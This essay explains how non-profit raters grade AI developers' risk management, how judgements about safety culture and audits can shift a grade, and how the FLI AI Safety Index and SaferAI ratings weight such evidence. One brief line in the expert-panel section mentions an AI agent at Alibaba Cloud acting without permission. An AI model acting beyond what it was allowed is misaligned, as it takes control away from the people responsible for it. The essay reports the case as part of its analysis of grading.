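# How AI developers are graded on risk, and how far judgements about safety culture and audits may change the grade

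## What a risk grade measures and how judgement enters it

A risk grade for an AI developer is a published score or letter for how well the company manages the severe risks its models could create, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks. Several non-profit organisations issue these grades. They work largely from documents, especially each developer's safety framework, the published policy that explains how it will identify, assess and limit those risks. But a policy rarely shows whether an engineer can object to a release without damaging her career, and an auditor's criticism is not expressed as a number. Such evidence is a qualitative factor, meaning that someone has to use judgement before it can count towards a score. Nuclear safety, finance and health care have adopted different rules for how far such judgement may change a grade.

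Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have the same documented controls: the same frameworks, the same tests before release, and the same kind of committee signing off. Birch also has a record of silencing staff who raise concerns. Should Birch get a lower grade, and if so, how much lower?

The main reason to say yes is that people operate the controls. A rule that no model ships until the testers report gives little protection if the testers have learned to keep bad news to themselves. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in his foreword to the agency's *INSAG-15* (2002) that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential and that the commitment of the workforce is equally important. Silence also makes the other evidence less reliable, because test reports and incident logs come from the same employees.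 Birch's paperwork may match Alder's partly because people at Birch do not write down the worst problems.

The reasons for caution mostly concern measurement. Outsiders tend to hear about silenced employees through leaks, lawsuits and the press, which expose some companies more than others, so a grader who deducts heavily for such reports may end up grading companies on how much publicity they get. "Somewhat lower" is therefore easy to defend but too vague to be much use. How much lower depends on what the grade is supposed to measure and on the rule that turns evidence into a grade.

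### Hazards, events and organisations

Scales that look alike can rate different things. Some rate a technology's hazard, meaning the harm it could do, while others rate the severity of an event that has already happened. Grades for AI developers usually aim to rate the quality of an organisation's risk management.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on two standards that help to distinguish a hazard from the organisation managing it. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, starts from hazards and defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad that would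 be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if it is not. A grade for risk management rates how well a company carries out these steps.

A good result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. A company with excellent management may have a model that could do enormous damage, while a start-up with no risk process may sell a product too weak to hurt anyone. Event records also mislead, since a careless company can go years without an accident and a careful one can be unlucky. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) calls it inappropriate to compare organisations by their event ratings, partly because serious events are so few. Birch's treatment of its staff bears on its management, so a grade that claims to measure management has a reason to take it into account, even though it does not make Birch's model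 any more capable.

Even the base grade, which is the result of the main criteria before any separate correction, involves choices. Most existing AI risk management standards date from before general-purpose models, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them. A grader of the leading developers therefore has to choose criteria before applying them.

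### What counts as evidence of safety culture

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". On the IAEA's *Safety Culture* web page, the definition now covers "protection and safety issues" generally, and employers have a duty to encourage open communication and a questioning attitude. For an AI developer, safety culture is the attitudes and habits that determine whether the organisation gives safety the attention it warrants, and treating safety as a priority matters most when it conflicts with a launch date.

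Nobody can observe an attitude directly, but INSAG argued that attitudes leave tangible signs, which an assessor should use to test the attitudes themselves. It also insisted that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and it expected every organisation that read its description of safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already". A written policy, a staff survey and a record of conduct are all signs, but each is evidence of a different thing.

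A policy is evidence of intent. INSAG treated the statement of safety policy as the primary indication of commitment at the top of a company, so its absence would be informative, though its presence is less so. In later guidance on self-assessment, the IAEA warns that documents may not reflect how an organisation thinks if it wrote them mainly for outside stakeholders, and that some organisations copy an industry approach with little modification. Both concerns could apply to safety frameworks, since developers publish them for outsiders and can read one another's.

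Surveys can show what employees believe, because everyone can answer the same questions anonymously. They can also show that departments see things very differently, which a single company-wide grade would hide. But the IAEA cautions that numerical results can look more precise than they are, that a survey may pick up symptoms without causes, and that a response rate below 70% weakens it further. Staff at Birch who have watched colleagues suffer for speaking up may also distrust the promise of anonymity, so reassuring results could reflect a fear of answering candidly.

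Conduct is the hardest of these to fake. *Safety Culture Oversight*, a journal article on nuclear regulation, describes an operator who cleared a control-room alarm during an inspection without checking the alarm card. He put the alarm down to maintenance work but could not explain the connection, which the inspector later found to be irrelevant. The plant's written procedures would not have revealed this, and a questionnaire probably would not have either. But this is a single observation, and the IAEA says the greatest risk of the method is generalising from a few observations. It adds that people behave differently when someone is watching. A record of past decisions, such as what happened to each employee who objected to a release, avoids the effect of being watched and, if it is long enough, reduces the risk of generalising from too few cases.

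The IAEA tells its safety culture assessors not to quantify qualitative findings at all, because doing so destroys their value, and it warns that fault-finding assessments make organisations defensive. This advice does not carry over directly to public grades, because it is meant to help companies learn about themselves, while public grades are for outsiders who need to compare companies. It does suggest that a culture score such as 43 out of 100 is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. A coarse judgement, such as "serious concern" or "no concern found", is easier to defend.

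### Audit findings and company statements

An audit finding is a conclusion that an independent examiner reaches by checking evidence against a stated standard. The usual vocabulary comes from ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing management systems. ERA's *Audit findings*, a glossary entry in which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces the 2018 edition, defines findings as the results of evaluating the collected evidence against the audit criteria. Findings indicate conformity or nonconformity, and they can also record good practice. The companion entry, ERA's *Audit evidence*, requires evidence to be relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, describes the same process as comparing the observed situation with the expected one, then concluding whether the organisation meets a criterion fully, partly or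 not at all. The Court's auditors also consider the audited body's reply before they settle a finding.

Suppose Birch announces that it has a confidential reporting channel and has never punished anyone for using it. This is a company statement. It may well be true, but Birch decided what to address and is the only source for the claim. An auditor would start from a criterion, for instance that the company must investigate each report within 30 days and must not penalise the person who made it. She would then check the case files and personnel records, interview some of the people involved, and reach a finding, such as that Birch met the criterion in nine of twelve cases. She can treat Birch's announcement as a claim to verify, but repeating it in an annual report does not make it a finding.

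For a public grade, an examiner's independence from the company matters more than whether the examination is called an audit. The 2012 edition of ISO 19011, quoted in Malaterre's *Prioritize audit findings* (2017), defines an audit as methodical, independent and documented. But BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which presents the edition that replaced the 2018 one, says the guidelines apply to internal as well as external audits. A company's own audit department can therefore satisfy the standard even if its head reports to the chief executive.

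It also matters whether the grader sees individual findings or only the auditor's overall verdict, which ERA's *Audit conclusion* describes as the outcome after considering the objectives and all the findings. The verdict might be favourable even if three of twelve findings are failures. Deciding how serious those failures are takes judgement, so audit evidence counts as a qualitative factor even when each finding is a matter of record.

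### Four ways into the grade

Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 100, with A for 80 and above, B for 60 to 79, C for 40 to 59, D for 20 to 39 and E below 20. Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both score 70 on documented controls. Assessors give Alder 70 and Birch 20 for safety culture.

The grader can make culture a weighted component, one ingredient of the base grade among others. With a weight of 10%, Birch's sum is:

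0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65, a B

Alder gets 70, also a B. The weight sets an unstated limit on how much the culture score can change the grade. A culture score of zero would lower Birch's total by only 7 points and leave it with the same letter. Some graders, such as the expert panels of the AI Safety Index, a report card on leading developers, don't fix weights in advance.

A bounded adjustment keeps culture out of the base grade and applies it afterwards, up to an adjustment limit, the largest number of steps by which the grade may move. If the assessors think Birch's record deserves a fall of three letters and the limit is one:

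B − min(3, 1) = C

Readers can see exactly what effect the judgement had. The limit protects Birch equally well whether or not the assessors have misjudged it. Some schemes allow judgement to move a grade in either direction, so Alder might rise to an A for an exemplary safety culture. Others allow adjustments only towards greater concern. On the nuclear event scale, for example, poor safety culture can raise an event's rating by one level.

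A ceiling is the highest grade allowed while some condition holds, whatever the other scores. If the rule is that no developer with a confirmed case of retaliation may get more than a D, then:

min(B, D) = D

Here the size of the fall depends on the company's starting grade. A developer graded A would lose three letters, and one already at E would lose nothing. Because a ceiling can lower a grade this far, it needs a condition that someone can establish has been met. An audit finding suits this purpose much better than a survey average.

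Culture can also act as a trigger for scrutiny and leave the grade alone:

B − 0 = B, plus an inspection

This approach is weak for a reader who sees only the letter grade. Its advantage is that thin evidence can prompt a closer inspection without damaging a company's reputation over a rumour. But it relies on somebody being able to carry out that inspection. A regulator can often demand the personnel files, while a non-profit grader generally has to ask for them.

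### Compensation

A weighted average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. This is called compensation, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) treats whether to permit it as a decision that every designer of an index has to make. The weights in an average set how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another, though people usually read them as statements of importance. With weights of 90% on controls and 10% on culture, one point on controls offsets nine points on culture. Birch could therefore cancel its 50-point deficit on culture by raising its controls score from 70 to about 75.6, which might take only a few better-written documents.

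Designers can make the exchange more expensive by multiplying scores instead of adding them. In a geometric average each score is raised to the power of its weight:

70^0.9 × 20^0.1 ≈ 61.8

Birch scores 61.8 under the geometric average, down from 65 under the ordinary one, and would need about 80.5 on controls to match Alder. The lower the culture score, the more each added point raises the average, which is why the OECD expects geometric averages to give countries a stronger incentive to improve their weakest areas. The same should hold for companies. High scores can still compensate for low ones, though. If a designer thinks no gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another, the OECD considers both kinds of average unsuitable and points to methods that rank the candidates on each criterion and discard the size of the gaps. A ceiling is a simpler way to get a similar result, since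 no score for documents can lift Birch above a D while the condition holds.

Weights can also arise by accident. If a scheme has nine indicators for documents and one for culture, and counts all ten equally, culture gets 10% of the weight without anyone having argued for it. The OECD notes that when two indicators track the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. A related kind of double counting occurs when one fact changes both the base grade and the adjustment, as it would if Birch lost points under "whistleblower protection" and then dropped a letter for culture because of the same three employees. Correlation alone does not prove that two indicators double count. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but one could still argue that they measured different aspects of innovation.

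The OECD accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, and asks designers to be open about their choices and to test how far the results depend on them. In such a test, using the ordinary average, Alder and Birch get the same letter grade at any culture weight up to 20%. Birch drops to a C above 20% and to a D above 60%.

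## The AI Safety Index: expert panels with no fixed weights

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades the leading developers, and each expert decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute is an American non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, especially AI. It publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July, and the institute's home page lists no later one.

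### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff start by choosing indicators, which are the specific questions on which they will collect evidence. The Summer 2026 edition has 37, sorted into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities, and who else tests them
- current harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, real incidents and military use
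- safety frameworks (4): the quality of each company's framework
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): company structure and whistleblowing
- information sharing (10): what a company discloses, which voluntary commitments it has joined and how it engages with lawmakers

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The main criterion was having one of the most capable models on a public leaderboard in April 2026. The staff also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and they kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten.

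The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: model documentation, safety frameworks, benchmark results, press investigations and assessments by outside researchers. In April the staff also sent each company a 35-question survey about things developers seldom disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers and what access they give outside testers. Five companies answered. The staff then compiled a grading sheet for each domain, with an entry for every company under every indicator.

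Seven reviewers received these sheets, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, professors working on AI safety; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter for the whole domain rather than a mark for each indicator, and the institute set no fixed weights for combining the indicators. It supplied a one-line description of what each letter means. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could fail or all could get an A.

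Letters turn into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The staff then average twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

So the weights are open inside a domain but fixed between domains, where each counts for one sixth.

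| Company | Overall score | Letter | Winter 2025 letter | Governance letter | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | no |
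| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | no |

Comparisons with the Winter 2025 grades need care because only 35 of the indicators carry over from that edition. The two new ones cover a company's response to major safety incidents and the military use of its systems. Both belong to the current harms domain, where reviewers now weigh nine indicators instead of seven. Since there are no fixed weights, nobody can recalculate the old grades with the new indicators included. xAI answered earlier surveys but not this one, and its fall from D to F might reflect that, worse conduct, or the new indicators.

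### Where culture and outside review enter

Birch's habit of silencing staff, in the earlier example, would come up most directly under the governance indicator "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The institute's staff look for documented whistleblowing cases, resignations over safety, leaks, and what leaders say about internal critics. They also look at non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, and at whether the company enforces them. The institute wants behaviour and outcomes to count here, not written policy.

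The Index defines best practice as having an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. None of the nine company entries cites such a survey, and most of the material is news coverage of disputes. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, accusing her of sexual discrimination. A Google sales employee claimed retaliation, and a judge in London dismissed her claims. Alibaba dismissed a woman in 2021 after she had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. These cases may tell us something about how a company treats people who complain, but some have little connection with AI safety, and the companies dispute several of them. The Index's staff found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left them little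 to evaluate, while others gave the companies some credit for the absence of reported retaliation.

Culture also appears in the safety frameworks domain, under "Risk Governance", an indicator the institute borrowed from SaferAI, a non-profit with its own ratings. The indicator covers clear ownership of risks, independent oversight, a "safety-oriented culture" and disclosure, so culture is only one part of one indicator. The published comments in this domain are mostly about formal authority. Reviewers objected, for instance, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that xAI has no advisory, audit or oversight body. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither is evidence about employees' attitudes.

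The index covers outside review mainly in its risk assessment domain. Under "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", the staff check whether a company hires independent experts to verify its own tests for dangerous capabilities and to judge how it interpreted the results. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". Several developers let outsiders test their models, which is different from having them review the company's own tests. OpenAI, for example, gave outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, access to early versions of GPT-5.5, but it kept the final say over what its published safety document included from their reports.

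The nine entries for this indicator are identical, so it can't distinguish one company from another. Lacking such a review evidently doesn't cap grades at a low level either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment without one. It is also unclear how a review that found serious errors would affect a developer's grade. The institute values both commissioning a review and publishing it unredacted, so the index's reviewers would have to decide whether to raise the grade for openness or lower it for what the auditor found.

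Reviewers would also have to decide how far a bad reporting culture, or a missing or critical audit, should move a grade, because the method doesn't specify it. One reviewer could ignore a case of retaliation and another could fail the company over it. In the governance domain, an A requires "strong whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems" and a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent application, but none of the five grade descriptions mentions culture or retaliation. The closest thing to a numerical rule is an instruction to weigh evidence from the past 24 months twice as heavily as older evidence. This helps a reviewer compare a recent case with an old one, but it doesn't establish how far either should lower the grade.

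If a reviewer weighted every indicator in a domain equally, reporting culture would make up a quarter of governance and about 4.2% of the overall score. Independent review would make up 2.8%, and each indicator in the information-sharing domain, which has many, only 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score, more than four times as much as testing for dangerous capabilities. Probably no one would choose these proportions deliberately. They result from how the staff sorted the indicators into domains. The OECD's handbook warns about this kind of accidental weighting, though the Index's reviewers are free to correct it.

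The institute concedes that its focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The evidence it collects does seem to underrepresent culture. It is harder to know whether the grades undervalue it too, because a reviewer can weigh culture heavily even with little evidence. For example, one vivid story about a fired employee might count for more than it should.

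### Meta's policy and its conduct

Meta is the clearest case of conduct counting against a written policy. The institute's own staff score the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, each worth up to 10 points. The items fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group averages. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company got more than 1.0.

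Meta earned full marks for keeping whistleblowers' identities confidential, for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, and for protecting employees who report a breach of its safety framework. It got zero on the item requiring an explicit statement that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety, and that item turned out to matter.

Meta's track-record entry concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, claiming that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The entry also lists earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at Meta that the US labour board found illegal. In its recommendations,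 the institute calls the policy scores "reasonable but undermined" by Meta's enforcement of the agreement and other suppression of dissent, and it advises the company to bring its culture into line with its policy. Meta's governance grade was a D+.

The Wynn-Williams case deserves some weight as evidence about AI safety, though less than a confirmed case of retaliation against a safety researcher would. She was a policy executive, not an AI researcher, and an arbitration over a contract doesn't establish that anyone at Meta has hidden a problem with a model. But the case bears on whether the written protections would work when someone needed them, because an engineer at Meta who is deciding whether to speak up can see what happened to her, and the company's promises of confidentiality don't change that.

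Double counting is a risk here. The staff gave Meta no points for lacking an exception to its non-disparagement agreements, then listed the enforcement of such an agreement under its track record. A fixed formula would deduct points for both. A reviewer who gives a single grade for the whole domain can see that the two facts are related and avoid penalizing Meta twice, but readers cannot tell whether any reviewer did.

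The published grades also don't show how much the Wynn-Williams case lowered Meta's grade. The policy scores of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are within 0.3 of each other, yet their governance grades are B, C- and C, so most of the difference must come from something other than policy quality. Conduct may be one reason, since reviewers found the records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind inconsistent with their policies, and there was no known retaliation case at Anthropic. But the three companies also have different corporate structures, and Google DeepMind is the only one that hasn't published its whistleblowing policy. The grades don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

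### How much one judgement can change

The institute gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, although that score is much closer to 2.7, the value of a B-, than to 2.3, the value of a C+. The institute probably rounds down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. Its description of the method includes no rounding rule, but rounding down reproduces every letter in the table. Rounding to the nearest value would have given six of the nine companies a different letter: a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI, a D for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and a D- for xAI and DeepSeek.

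When a company's six domain letters are converted back into numbers and averaged, the result is lower than the published overall score in all nine cases (2.55 against 2.66 for Anthropic, for example), as one would expect if the institute also rounds the domain letters down.

The institute's score table gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+, for a score of 2.28, but a sentence in the results chapter gives it a C+ for the same score. 민 (2026) also reports a C in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*. Rounding down gives a C, so the C+ in the results chapter is probably a mistake.

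The rounding matters because Anthropic was only 0.04 short of a B-. If its average in any one domain had been 0.3 higher, which is a typical step between neighbouring grades, the overall score would have risen by a sixth of that:

0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05

2.66 + 0.05 = 2.71, a B-

Moving a domain average by 0.3 takes more than one person, however. Every reviewer in the domain would have to go up a step, or a few of them would have to go up by more. If a single reviewer changes a grade by *d* points and *n* reviewers graded the domain, the overall score changes by:

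*d* ÷ (6 × *n*)

The institute's account of its method does not give *n* for each domain. It has seven reviewers in all, so the plausible range is small:

| Reviewers in the domain | One reviewer moves by 0.3 | One reviewer moves by a full letter (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

If one reviewer had graded Anthropic slightly higher, its letter grade would not have changed. If one reviewer had raised their grade by a full letter, Anthropic's grade would have changed in a domain with three reviewers but not in one with five. Averaging therefore protects fairly well against one reviewer's eccentric view of safety culture, but not against a view that the whole panel shares.

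The fixed weight of each domain also sets an unannounced limit on how far a failure in that domain can lower the overall grade. Anthropic's B for governance means a score of at least 3.0 and less than 3.3. If a scandal led every reviewer to give it an F there instead, its overall score would fall by between 0.50 and 0.55, to about 2.1. Even a total collapse in reporting culture would therefore lower the company's grade by one step on the published scale, from C+ to C, provided that reviewers counted it only in the governance domain. But they might also count it under safety frameworks, because culture is part of risk governance too. If the scandal led to an F in both domains, Anthropic's overall score would fall to between 1.6 and 1.7, near the border between D+ and C-. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers count the same facts in one domain or two, and the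 institute gives them no rule about that.

A company's distance from a grade boundary matters just as much. Meta needed another 0.38 points overall to reach a C-. To gain them from governance alone, its score in that domain would have had to rise by about 2.3 points, from a D+ to at least a B+. Even if reviewers had disregarded the Wynn-Williams case, Meta's overall letter grade would very probably have stayed the same. In the other direction, Meta had only 0.02 points to spare, and a governance average one step lower would have reduced its overall grade to a D. The numerical score therefore shows the effect of a judgement about culture better than the letter grade does.

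### Disclosure, secrecy and advocacy

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers agreed. Three Cs average 2.0, and so do an A, a C and an F. Three Cs would suggest that the evidence is clear, while a wide spread would suggest that the grade depends on whom the institute invited. Keeping names secret is reasonable, since academics may judge a company more frankly if it can't identify who failed it, but this doesn't justify hiding the spread. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names, although with very few reviewers a company might still guess who gave them.

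A more basic problem is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute says it cannot verify their claims independently, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In the whistleblowing scores, for example, staff award no points where they have no information, so a zero can mean that a company lacks a protection or that it never mentioned it. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has published no policy and did not answer the survey, and it scored 0.5. Google hasn't published a full policy either, but it described its arrangements in the survey and scored 5.6.

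Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and all four finished below the five companies that did. Answering may not be what raised those five companies' grades, since companies with good practices have more reason to answer. Z.ai, which answered but skipped the whistleblowing questions, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Still, a company that doesn't answer can lose credit for it more than once, under the indicators that lack evidence, the indicator for publishing a whistleblowing policy, and the indicator that records whether it answered the survey.

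The usual reply is that companies can fix this whenever they like. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times". For a public grade, the reply is partly right, because outsiders can't rely on protections that nobody will describe to them. This justifies a low mark for transparency. But a reader who sees an F for governance could easily conclude that Mistral treats its employees badly, which the missing information doesn't show.

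Mistral objects that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reports. It releases open models, which users can download and modify. The objection seems fair on some points. For example, the index has an indicator for preventing users from removing safeguards by further training, and a developer has much less control over that once the model is on someone else's computer. But Mistral failed five of the six domains, including governance, which covers company structure and whistleblowing, and a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

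Critics can also point out that the grader is a campaigning organisation. The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and it chooses the indicators, collects the evidence and selects the panel. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could manage its risks carefully and still disagree with that statement. Some reviewers have strong public positions too. In a comment published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

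The institute defends the index by saying that it leaves the grading to outside experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the sheets they worked from. Anyone can check the entry on Meta and argue that it is unfair. The endorsement indicator is one of ten in its domain and would count for under 2% of the overall score if reviewers weighed the ten equally. These are good answers to a charge of manipulation, but weaker ones to the worry that people who share a general outlook chose both the questions and the panel. Averaging the reviewers' grades cancels out their differences, but not the views they share.

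### The case for leaving weights to experts

Fixed weights would avoid much of this. The best reason not to use them is that the importance of a fact often depends on details that nobody can foresee when designing a formula. The current harms domain has nine indicators, four of them safety benchmarks. With equal weights, a company's record of serious incidents would decide one ninth of the domain grade, whatever the incidents were. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated large numbers of sexual images of children, and xAI got an F in that domain. Most people would agree that good benchmark results shouldn't offset something like that. Reviewers could also give credit for a company's response to an incident, as one did in saying that Alibaba Cloud had "properly addressed" a case of an AI agent acting without permission.

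Experts can discount paper commitments in the same way. Four companies without a safety framework had signed general safety pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". A scheme that counted documents would also have missed the most important fact about Meta, that it was enforcing an agreement of the kind that discourages people from using the protections in its policy. For culture in particular, the evidence is a few very different stories, so a formula may only hide the judgement involved in turning each story into a number.

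Without fixed weights, reviewers can treat companies inconsistently, as they did over military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. By the institute's account, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which had at least kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They may have had reason to single it out, since Anthropic moved early into national security work and press reports linked its model to a strike on a school. But a grader with even a rough rule for military use would have had to apply it to the others. Judgements about culture could be inconsistent in the same way, because a reviewer who has followed one company's disputes closely may mark it down for conduct they miss at other companies. The institute acknowledges a tension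 between expert discretion and consistency across panellists.

A modest change would keep most of the benefit and show how much evidence on culture affects grades. Reviewers could record the grade they would have given a company without that evidence, alongside the grade they actually gave. The institute could average both and publish the difference, without fixing the size of the adjustment beforehand. After a few editions, it would also have a record of how far experts think culture should move a grade, which would be a much better basis for setting an adjustment limit than anything available now.

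## SaferAI's ratings: fixed criteria and small weights for culture and audit

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, gives every criterion a fixed, published weight, whereas the AI Safety Index leaves the weighting to its panel. Anyone can therefore work out how many points a fact about culture or audit is worth in SaferAI's ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) explains the method and gives the results.

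### From wording to a percentage

The team read only the safety frameworks of twelve companies, all of which had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish one. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, they include firms that seldom appear in safety rankings, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also drawn on research papers and on model cards, the documents in which a developer describes a particular model. The team narrowed the scope because a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. It also didn't want to favour companies that publish a lot.

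The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification (9 criteria): how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation (15): how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model needs stronger protection
- risk treatment (21): security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring
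- risk governance (20): who decides, who may challenge the decision, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency

Assessors give each criterion one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A 0 means the company doesn't mention the subject, a 50 means decent information with important gaps, and a 100 means the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher made the first pass on governance, another did the other three dimensions, and two more checked all the scores for consistency between companies. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), the team published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks the assessors misread, which it couldn't do if the score were a panel's average.

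OpenAI's audit score is a simple example of the arithmetic. The company got 0% for internal audit. It got 50% for external audit, because it requires outside checks of its security controls and safeguards but doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework. The two criteria count equally, audit makes up 20% of governance, and governance makes up 25% of the total:

(0 + 50) ÷ 2 = 25%

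25 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.25 points out of 100

In the table below, the audit column is the average of each company's two published audit scores.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Audit | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 58% | 47% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
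| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 25% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 58% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 37% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 5% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 13% | 7% |

The overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the team set what it calls an aspirational benchmark, with criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues call this the "peer ceiling", but it is only a point of comparison and doesn't cap any company's score.

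For governance alone, combining the best scores would give 75%, against a median of 20%, the largest such gap among the four dimensions. One possible explanation is that risk committees and audit departments are familiar institutions that AI companies could adopt but haven't. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because fewer people press them to deliver, which could explain some of the high scores.

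Internal audit is almost absent from the frameworks. Seven companies scored zero, and Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, for placing its framework under its existing corporate audit procedures. Scores for external audit were higher. G42 scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, but it limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic followed its procedures without checking whether they reduced risk.

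G42 came third overall and first for audit, but SaferAI had helped to write the company's framework. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check the quotes behind each score. Even so, a company has an obvious advantage when the people who set the criteria help to draft its framework.

Culture has three equally weighted criteria: tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. NVIDIA got the best score for risk culture (75%) because it describes safety drills and risk-aware habits in engineers' daily work. Anthropic and G42 both got 90% for speak-up culture because they promised channels for anonymous reports. Anthropic also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public, a protection that Meta's whistleblowing policy lacked. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for speak-up culture, and six of those scored zero.

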